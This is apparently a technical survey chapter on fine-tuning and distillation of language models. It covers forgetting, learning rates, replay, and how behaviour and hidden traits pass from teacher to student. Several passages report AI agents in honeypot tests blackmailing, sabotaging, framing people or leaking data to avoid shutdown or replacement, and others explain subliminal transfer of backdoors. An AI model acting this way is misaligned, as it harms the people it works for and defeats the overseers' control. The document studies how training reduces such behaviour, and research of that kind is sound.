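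To look for the cause, the researchers used a much smaller network that recognised clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further to distinguish even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image, so many different sets of answers would have earned a perfect score. The KL divergence between the network's outputs on the digit task before and after this training predicted how much it forgot about clothing, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. In the language models, the KL divergence gave an $R^2$ of 0.71.

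SFT even forgot less than RL when it used the correct digit labels calculated to change the network least. In language models, forgetting depended more on the source of the training text than on whether the method learned from wrong answers. One of the methods that forgot little was equivalent to SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from the student.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against GRPO, an RL method that compares several of the student's answers to each prompt. The table gives changes in percentage points. Losses are averages over tasks outside the training data, and a negative loss is an improvement.

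| Student and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
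| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following more than RL did, but caused larger losses elsewhere. It could severely damage ordinary conversation. Before training, the Llama student's chat answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles they won none, while after RL on the same puzzles they won 42.0%.

Training a student on its own text did not always prevent this loss. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned students on correct answers that the students had written before training began. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the teacher's answers. This seems to conflict with the harmless control in the May 2026 experiments. One possible reason is that the students in those experiments trained on varied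 chat, while Chen and colleagues' students trained on a single narrow task. Having the student generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the loss to little or nothing in the two Qwen models they tested.

The two groups also disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama student, RL on arithmetic produced a KL divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while SFT on general knowledge produced a smaller divergence, 48.4, and the 28.9-point loss. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model learned the new task faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT disrupted more of its existing internal circuits.

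*SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* (2026) also reports that SFT damaged general coding ability, while RL did not noticeably do so, when models were trained to fix bugs while changing as little code as possible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that forgetting depends on how well the teacher matches the student. After SFT on text from Qwen3-32B, a Gemma student forgot much more broadly than a Qwen student.

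### How much depends on the learning rate

The strongest challenge to these comparisons is *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), in which Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue that much of the reported forgetting came from the training settings. Developers usually choose the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, to get the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead chose the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update) that gave the highest total when they added the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities.

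In a tool-use test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gentler settings lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points, about one question out of 97, but preserved 9.27 more points of the model's earlier performance. In a repeat of Chen and colleagues' worst case, the Llama model that learned general knowledge, SFT with different settings matched RL's gain and caused essentially no forgetting.

Chen and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate with students' own answers reduced forgetting, but the models never reached the same score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues also used smaller batches, which allow more updates in the same number of passes over the data. This may explain part of the difference.

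Gentle settings did not remove every trade-off. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with the method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a form of on-policy distillation whose teacher is a copy of the student that can see the demonstration. The two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use, but on bar-exam questions SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while the on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With losses limited to 3 points, SFT could gain 7.3 points, compared with 18.5 for the on-policy method.

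Most of the forgetting in these tests occurred on tasks that required the model to write a response, such as mathematics and code. Multiple-choice scores were steadier, which broadly fits the May 2026 results. Developers who test only with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss most of the forgetting.

Several other experiments support lower learning rates. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 54.4% after ordinary SFT but only to 68.9% with a lower rate. Its mathematics scores were nearly the same at both rates. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that mild SFT raised a mathematics score from 44.8% to 51.2% with essentially no loss elsewhere. Aggressive SFT lowered the same score to 42.0% and reduced MMLU from 43.6% to 36.4%.

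But a lower learning rate can do more harm if training stops early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model for one pass on reasoning data. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate barely helped. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign in the training loss or the size of the weight changes, so developers have to measure retention directly. Three well-chosen benchmarks were enough to pick the same settings as all nine in their full set.

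### Remedies that stay within SFT

Besides gentler settings, the simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the student's own answers into the training data. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this on Qwen3-32B. To 9,963 Claude Opus responses that applied a philosophy of impermanence, intended to make the student less self-interested, they added 2,956 answers the student had written to generic prompts. They measured ability with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and behaviour with simulated scenarios in which the model could let someone die or leak data.

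| Training | GPQA score | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's responses mixed with the student's own answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's responses, then a round on the student's own answers | 71% | 41% |
| Responses on the philosophy written by the student itself | 61% | 12% |

Mixing from the start preserved both the ability and the new behaviour. A later round of training on the student's own text restored the ability but removed nearly all of the new behaviour. That result came from a separate training run, so the exact difference between the two approaches is uncertain.

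The replay answers had to come from the student. The student scored 72% on GPQA when it was trained with its own answers to generic prompts, but only 39% when Claude Sonnet answered the same prompts. Training lowered scores partly because the student more often failed to give a final answer. In one run without replay, it gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before training. It also did worse on the questions it finished.

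Another remedy is to have the student paraphrase the teacher. De la Fuente and Conmy started with GPT-4.1 responses that expressed concern for animals or argued against shutting the model down. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. The student's GPQA score fell from about 73% to between 67% and 69% after training on its own rewrites, and to between 57% and 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. But GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the intended behaviour more strongly than the student's did.

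Rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved GPQA performance about as well as the student's own rewrites, so a teacher from the same family may be close enough to the student. The damage was greater when the text was less probable under the student, even though perplexity had been a poor predictor in the May 2026 experiments. Off-model rewrites did not clearly do extra damage on MMLU or a set of mathematics problems, so their effect may be narrower than the GPQA results suggest.

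Developers can also keep the teacher's text but leave some tokens out of the loss. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to tokens where the student confidently predicts one continuation but the training text contains another. Masking those tokens nearly eliminated forgetting in its tests. De la Fuente and Conmy masked the 5% of Claude's tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability, which raised the GPQA score from 48% to 63% while keeping misbehaviour at about 4%.

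Replay has other support. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that removing self-generated examples from safety training left safety scores about the same but lowered nearly all the general scores. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with both the original model's answers and some of its training data mixed into the new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) found that self-generated text nearly eliminated forgetting even at high learning rates. This method failed when pretraining had already filled most of the model's capacity, because the model then had to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

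Replay is less effective when the teacher's text damages the skill it is meant to improve. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasons well, on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions to programming problems. They compared several ways of having the student help write the data.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 18.8% |
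| Teacher's solutions | 41.3% | 8.7% |
| Half teacher's, half student's | 45.5% | 11.9% |
| Student's solutions, written after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5% | 14.2% |
| Student's best of five, chosen by the teacher | 54.6% | 18.3% |
| Teacher and student writing alternate passages | 62.9% | 25.4% |

Only the last method improved both scores. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", the teacher writes the passages that solve the problem, and two small models decide when to switch. The student then writes the final answer. This keeps the teacher's method in a style familiar to the student, but it takes more work than replay because both models must help write each solution. Huang and colleagues trained for up to nine passes at a single learning rate, so gentler settings might have improved the simpler methods' results.

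## How well good behaviour, and bad traits, pass from teacher to student

De la Fuente and Conmy's Qwen student misbehaved far less after SFT on Claude's responses, so a student can learn conduct as well as skills from its teacher. But developers can't write a response for every situation a model will encounter, so the value of such training depends largely on how the student behaves in situations its examples don't cover.

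### Resisting a temptation and explaining why

Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved well in ordinary chat but sometimes badly in fictional tests that researchers call honeypots. In a honeypot, the model works as an agent with a goal and discovers an unethical way to pursue it. In one, it reads in company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Others give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

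In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of chat without tools. They think the model fell back in other settings on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

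The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on situations resembling the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots, and they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Average misbehaviour across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then generated new responses with instructions in the model's system prompt, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, as in context distillation. The assistant resisted the temptation in these transcripts too, but it more often discussed its ethical obligations. In one transcript, it reasoned that altering performance data would falsify records, and decided to object openly through the proper channels. Training on responses written with the best set of instructions reduced misbehaviour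 to about 3%.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Resisting similar temptations, with ethical reasons | 29M tokens | about 3% |
| Resisting similar temptations, with ethical reasons, larger set | 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3M tokens | about 1% |

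Dataset size doesn't explain the drop from 15% to 3%, because results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset they rechecked to 8,000 transcripts. The assistant also made the same decision in both sets, so the difference must come from how the responses were written. The added reasons are the most obvious explanation, but the instructions may also have changed the tone or made the assistant more deferential, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The reasons appeared in the text a user would see, because the researchers had switched off Claude's separate reasoning.

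In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the grid's operators and executives should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The assistant never faces a temptation or uses a tool, yet 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as a honeypot dataset 28 times larger.

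### How Claude wrote the advice

The advice went through more revision than the honeypot responses, so its subject may not account for the whole difference. Claude produced it in six steps, guided by its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why:

1. The pipeline splits the constitution into sections, so that different prompts can address different parts.
2. Claude invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
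3. Claude drafts a prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviews the draft and rewrites it, for example to remove details that a real user wouldn't include.
5. Claude answers, with a temporary system prompt encouraging it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Skipping the prompt rewrite in step 4 left misbehaviour at 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. Skipping the final rewrite left it at 19%, barely below the 22% before training. The model that wrote the step 5 answers had already been told to follow the constitution, so asking for good answers once was not enough. This test shows that the final rewrite mattered, but it doesn't identify which of the changes made in that rewrite were responsible.

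Anthropic used Sonnet 4 to write the training data instead of the more capable Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour the team wanted to remove. When the aim is to improve behaviour, how well a teacher behaves can therefore matter more than how capable it is.

### Targeted tests and wider audits

A low score on the honeypot tests can be misleading if the training data resembled them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on synthetic honeypots lowered misbehaviour on the targeted tests but not on a separate automated assessment that covers more kinds of misbehaviour. The advice-trained model had the best overall score on an older version of that assessment.

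Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differed in other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence. Training on something close to a test makes the test less useful as a warning, because the score improves whether or not the underlying problem is fixed.

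The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Unlike ordinary SFT data, these weren't answers to a user. After training on a large set of them, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later RL.

Turning the same documents into chat answers taught the constitution's content less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that answers containing unfamiliar facts can teach the assistant to make things up, much as they did in the hallucination experiments.

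Despite these successes, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December. He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The evidence is more encouraging for failures that developers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents could try many methods and keep whichever raised the score, which developers can't do for a failure they haven't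 yet thought to measure.

### Why demonstrations leave values open

Two students that give the same probabilities on every training prompt have the same SFT loss, even if they behave differently on other prompts. Which value a student learns from its examples therefore depends on what it already knows and how training changes its weights, not just on the loss.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with opinions about cheese. Their training conversations included preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, without the reasons for them. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is associated with America, or because of its taste.

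The researchers wrote two specifications, documents that set out a model's intended values. One explained the cheese preferences by a commitment to affordability, the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The model trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

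The demonstrations still mattered: models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations, expressed the intended value less consistently in new areas. The demonstrations trained the model to act on the interpretation that the documents supplied.

The researchers then tried the method on an email agent that learns it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger someone to prevent this. The SFT data contained only short conversations without tools. The table shows how often the agent misbehaved.

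| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen2.5-32B, training on documents before SFT matched the results of SFT alone while using about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misbehaviour without the documents when it had enough SFT data that included written reasoning, so enough demonstrations can sometimes make up for what they leave unexplained.

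Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They started with a specification of five rules, then either explained the values behind each rule or split the rules into many narrower ones, keeping the two versions equally long. Both versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with narrower rules.

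### Superficial and shallow alignment

The idea that a few demonstrations can bring out behaviour a model has already learned became prominent in 2023. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Crowd workers judged the model's answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people.

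LIMA's safety results were weaker. In 13 of its 1,000 training examples, the response fully or partly declined a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit, where recognising the format of a refusal doesn't help much.

Later experiments showed that the content of a small dataset matters too. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared the LIMA data with 1,000 task-specific examples, using Llama 3 8B. The task-specific examples produced much better results in mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. The OpenThoughts students kept improving as their training data grew to a million examples.

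The dispute is partly about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have variously argued that a model needs few examples, few changed weights or little prompting. A small change can still have large effects. Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice were tiny next to a pretraining dataset, but training on them changed what Claude did in situations the advice never described.

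*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) described shallow training in a more literal sense. It compared safety-trained models with their base models and found that their predictions differed mostly at the first few tokens of an answer. A base model usually continued safely if its answer began with a refusal phrase, even though it had no safety training. Safety-trained models were much more likely to produce harmful text once an answer had started harmfully.

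SFT can change the opening of a refusal more than the rest because the loss makes larger corrections where the student gives the teacher's token a low probability. At each position, it pushes up the score of the teacher's token in proportion to $1-q$, where $q$ is the student's probability for that token. Suppose the teacher's refusal begins "I cannot help with that", and the base model starts with "I" only 5% of the time but writes "that" 90% of the time after "I cannot help with". The push is then proportional to 0.95 on "I" and 0.10 on "that". Once training has made the opening likely, the rest of the refusal follows from what the base model had already learned.

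*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that updates stay concentrated on early tokens throughout training in both SFT and DPO. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) puts more emphasis on early tokens' influence on every later prediction, and extends the argument to RL from human feedback. On either account, shallow alignment isn't unique to SFT.

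SFT data also lacks examples of recovering from a harmful start, because people asked to demonstrate a refusal don't begin with a harmful answer and then change their minds. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and turn into a refusal, which is the same remedy as for compounding error. Training on these examples affected later tokens more and often made the models more robust.

Newer work tries to teach a character as well as refusals. For *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Max invent an honest, kind and principled person. A strong model then answered questions from personality tests and a values survey as that person would, along with a few harmful requests. The researchers expanded these answers into varied scenarios and trained students on them. These students generally resisted harmful openings better than students trained by standard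 safety SFT, and refused fewer harmless requests. Part of the benefit may come from the examples being more varied than plain refusals, as was also true of Anthropic's advice data.

### Safety data from another model family

A student's relation to its teacher can also affect how much it learns from safety examples. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) studied STAR-1, a small set of safety examples with written reasoning, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They measured safety with AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, using a reward model to score answers from 0 to 1.

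SFT on STAR-1 raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student from 0.37 to 0.76. IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview gained only 0.02. Granite started out safer but ended up below the DeepSeek student, so it still had room to improve.

The researchers suggest that R1's style of reasoning suited a student that had already learned from R1. As evidence, they found that the DeepSeek student assigned higher probability to the less predictable parts of the STAR-1 text. Their explanation is plausible, given how strongly style affected students in mathematics. But the two models also had different architectures and pretraining data, so we can't tell from one comparison which difference mattered.

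Jia and colleagues also trained with RL on the STAR-1 prompts, using a separate reward model to score the responses. AIR-Bench, their other safety test, measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, before | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek student, SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
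| DeepSeek student, RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

RL gave the best safety scores in both models, although SFT achieved most of the improvement in the DeepSeek student. The effects on reasoning were small and mixed. RL also used the reward model's judgements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Neither safety test measures whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

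The choice of SFT data mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. SafeChain, another safety dataset with written reasoning, left the DeepSeek student's AttaQ score at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.49. The researchers attribute these results to SafeChain's less careful filtering.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Filtering can remove bad examples that a reader or judge model would recognise, but a teacher can pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. After filtering out explicit references to the animal, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than before. Later studies found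 that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, can also pass to a student subliminally.

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Training the teacher to favour owls changes weights that also slightly affect which numbers it writes. Because the student started from the same weights, training it to match those numbers can move its weights in a similar direction, which also makes it more likely to choose owls.

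A simplified version of the proof needs only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let $d$ be the direction in which changing them most quickly reduces the loss used to teach the preference. The teacher takes a small step to $\theta_0+\epsilon d$. If $J(x)$ records how the model's outputs on input $x$ respond to each weight, the teacher's outputs change by about $\epsilon J(x)d$. The student then takes a step $s$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Up to the learning rate,

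$$s\approx\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,d\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot s\approx\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J(x)\,d\|^2\big]\ge 0.$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's. To a first approximation, it reduces the loss used to train the teacher to prefer owls, or leaves it unchanged if that preference doesn't affect the training outputs. This holds even if the inputs never mention animals. The same reasoning applies to good traits, so training on text unrelated to ethics can also move a student towards a well-behaved teacher that started from the same model.

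The theorem assumes small steps and a student trained on the teacher's full, unfiltered outputs. The number experiments used sampled and filtered text, which adds noise and changes the distribution, so the proof explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher, the formula no longer contains the squared length, and the two steps may point in different directions.

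### How much the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that the teacher and student must share an initialisation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that this is because the student can learn the right preference from a pattern in the numbers only if its internal structure links the two in the same way as the teacher's.

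In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found transfer without a shared start, though it is usually much weaker. They repeated the number experiment on small base models, mostly with 160 million parameters, using many combinations of teacher, student and training settings. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control, and how much the probability typically rose for those students.

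| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

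Every pairing produced more such students than chance would explain. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but having one makes a large difference. Even when transfer is weak on average, it can be strong in a particular case. One Pythia student gained 61 points from a teacher with different initial weights and data order.

Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's sequences with random draws that matched the biased teacher's frequencies. The new sequences had no pattern in their order, but they still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models. In OLMo models they produced only 5–36%, so other patterns can matter too.

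These experiments don't show that the student comes to value what its teacher valued. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that a student of an owl-loving teacher might acquire only the concept of owls and mention them more. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the effect was much stronger on questions about preferences than in unrelated contexts, so the student wasn't just naming the animal everywhere. The transfer can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference often made its student more likely to express related preferences too.

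Training on text from a teacher closely related to the student tends to do less damage to the student's existing abilities, and the teacher's safety examples may be easier to learn from. But a close relation also makes subliminal transfer more likely, and checking the training text won't reliably reveal it.

Developers have to test the student itself, including for traits that its training data never mentions, because testing the teacher is not enough. Tang and colleagues gave teachers the same preference through differently arranged documents, then had students learn from the teachers' token probabilities. Teachers whose documents put the preference at the start were about as biased as those whose documents put it at the end, but they passed on much less of the bias.

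## When the student does exceed the teacher

A student trained by imitation can outperform its teacher. The earlier ceiling on the student's score holds only if developers train on everything the teacher writes, users sample the student at temperature 1, and the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A student that scores higher must draw on something besides one teacher's average behaviour, such as a filter that selects better responses, a sampling rule that favours the most common answer, other teachers with different weaknesses, or knowledge from its own pretraining.

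### Keeping only the better responses

In the earlier three-response example, discarding the worthless response raised a perfect imitator's score from 0.82 to 0.91. Keeping only the best response would raise it to 1.

Let $k(y)$ be the probability that a filter keeps response $y$. The average reward of the filtered data is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[r\,k]}{\mathbb{E}_p[k]}=\mathbb{E}_p[r]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(r,k)}{\mathbb{E}_p[k]}.$$

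The covariance measures how strongly the filter favours better responses. Discarding responses at random doesn't raise the average, however many are discarded. A filter that wrongly rejects half of the best responses and keeps everything else lowers the average to 0.72. The improvement comes from the filter's ability to tell better responses from worse ones, and SFT passes that improvement on to the student. Anthropic's advice data improved in a similar way when Claude revised its own answers using the constitution as the standard.

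Practitioners call this procedure rejection sampling. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used it to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on its own reasoning. They had questions with known answers but almost no worked solutions, so they used a loop:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The software keeps the attempts that reach the right answer.
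3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on those attempts.
4. The new model attempts the questions again, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

A question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data. For these questions, the researchers showed the model the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led to it, and deleted the hint before training. With this addition, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. The same model scored 60.0% when fine-tuned on answers alone, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

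Teacher and student were the same model here, so the new information came from the answer key. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the loop approximates RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $\hat z_i$ is the student's reasoning on question $i$, $\hat y_i$ its answer and $y_i$ the correct answer, the gradient of the expected number of correct answers is

$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)\,\nabla\ln q(\hat z_i,\hat y_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

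The logarithm is the usual SFT term, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is the filter. Unlike this formula, STaR uses the model's most likely attempt instead of a random one and takes many training steps on the same attempts.

Checking answers against a key doesn't always filter out bad reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a random guess with bad reasoning passes one time in five. Later methods keep the basic pattern, which *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes as sampling followed by verification. V-STaR also uses the failed attempts, by training a separate verifier on both right and wrong solutions. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this improved accuracy on code and mathematics tests by 4% to 17%.

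Filtering for correct answers barely helped the OpenThoughts students, but it can help a lot when the teacher is weak. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), keeping only a weak model's correct solutions raised the student's accuracy in three tests: from 42.4% to 54.2%, from 29.0% to 46.4%, and from 61.3% to 67.6%. The difference makes sense, because a filter has little to remove when the teacher is usually right.

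Developers may not have an answer key for the questions they care about. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) addressed this by training a small network to predict whether the teacher's answer was correct from the teacher's internal activations. They trained it on MMLU questions with known answers, then used it to choose training examples for five other multiple-choice tests. The table shows average accuracy on those tests.

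| | OLMo2-13B student, OLMo2-1B teacher | Qwen3-8B student, Qwen3-0.6B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| Student, random selection of teacher's answers | 74.7% | 83.8% |
| Student, teacher's most trusted answers | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| Student, correct answers | 81.2% | 85.2% |

The filter almost made up for the missing answer key, but it needed labelled data from a similar test. It was less reliable when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Both students had already scored far above their teachers before training, so the useful comparison is with each student's own earlier score.

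### Averaging out different mistakes

Data from several teachers can contain better answers than any one of them gives reliably. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model trained only to imitate a group can outperform its best member. Suppose $k$ experts are equally likely to answer any given question, with response distributions $f_1,\dots,f_k$. A perfect imitator learns their average, so its expected reward is

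$$J\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k f_i\Big)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k J(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i J(f_i).$$

At temperature 1, the student can't beat the best expert. Lowering the temperature to $\tau$ changes its probabilities to

$$q_\tau(y)\;\propto\;q(y)^{1/\tau}.$$

Suppose two chess players in the same position each play the best move 45% of the time and blunder the other 55%, but they make different blunders. A student that learns their average gives the best move a probability of 45% and each blunder 27.5%. At temperature 1, the student is no better than either player. At temperature 0.1, it plays the best move about 138 times as often as each blunder, and as the temperature approaches zero, its probability of playing the best move approaches 100%.

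As the sampling temperature approaches zero, the student gives the answer with the most support among the experts, which amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that if this vote beats the best expert, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

The same effect can occur with a single teacher whose errors are scattered. In the three-response example, sampling at a low temperature raises the perfect imitator's score from 0.82 to 1. A low temperature also helped Tomihari and Sato's student slightly outscore its teacher. But if the teacher's most common response were the worthless one, lowering the temperature would reduce the student's score to zero.

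To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the chess website Lichess. The training data gave the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the best players in its data.

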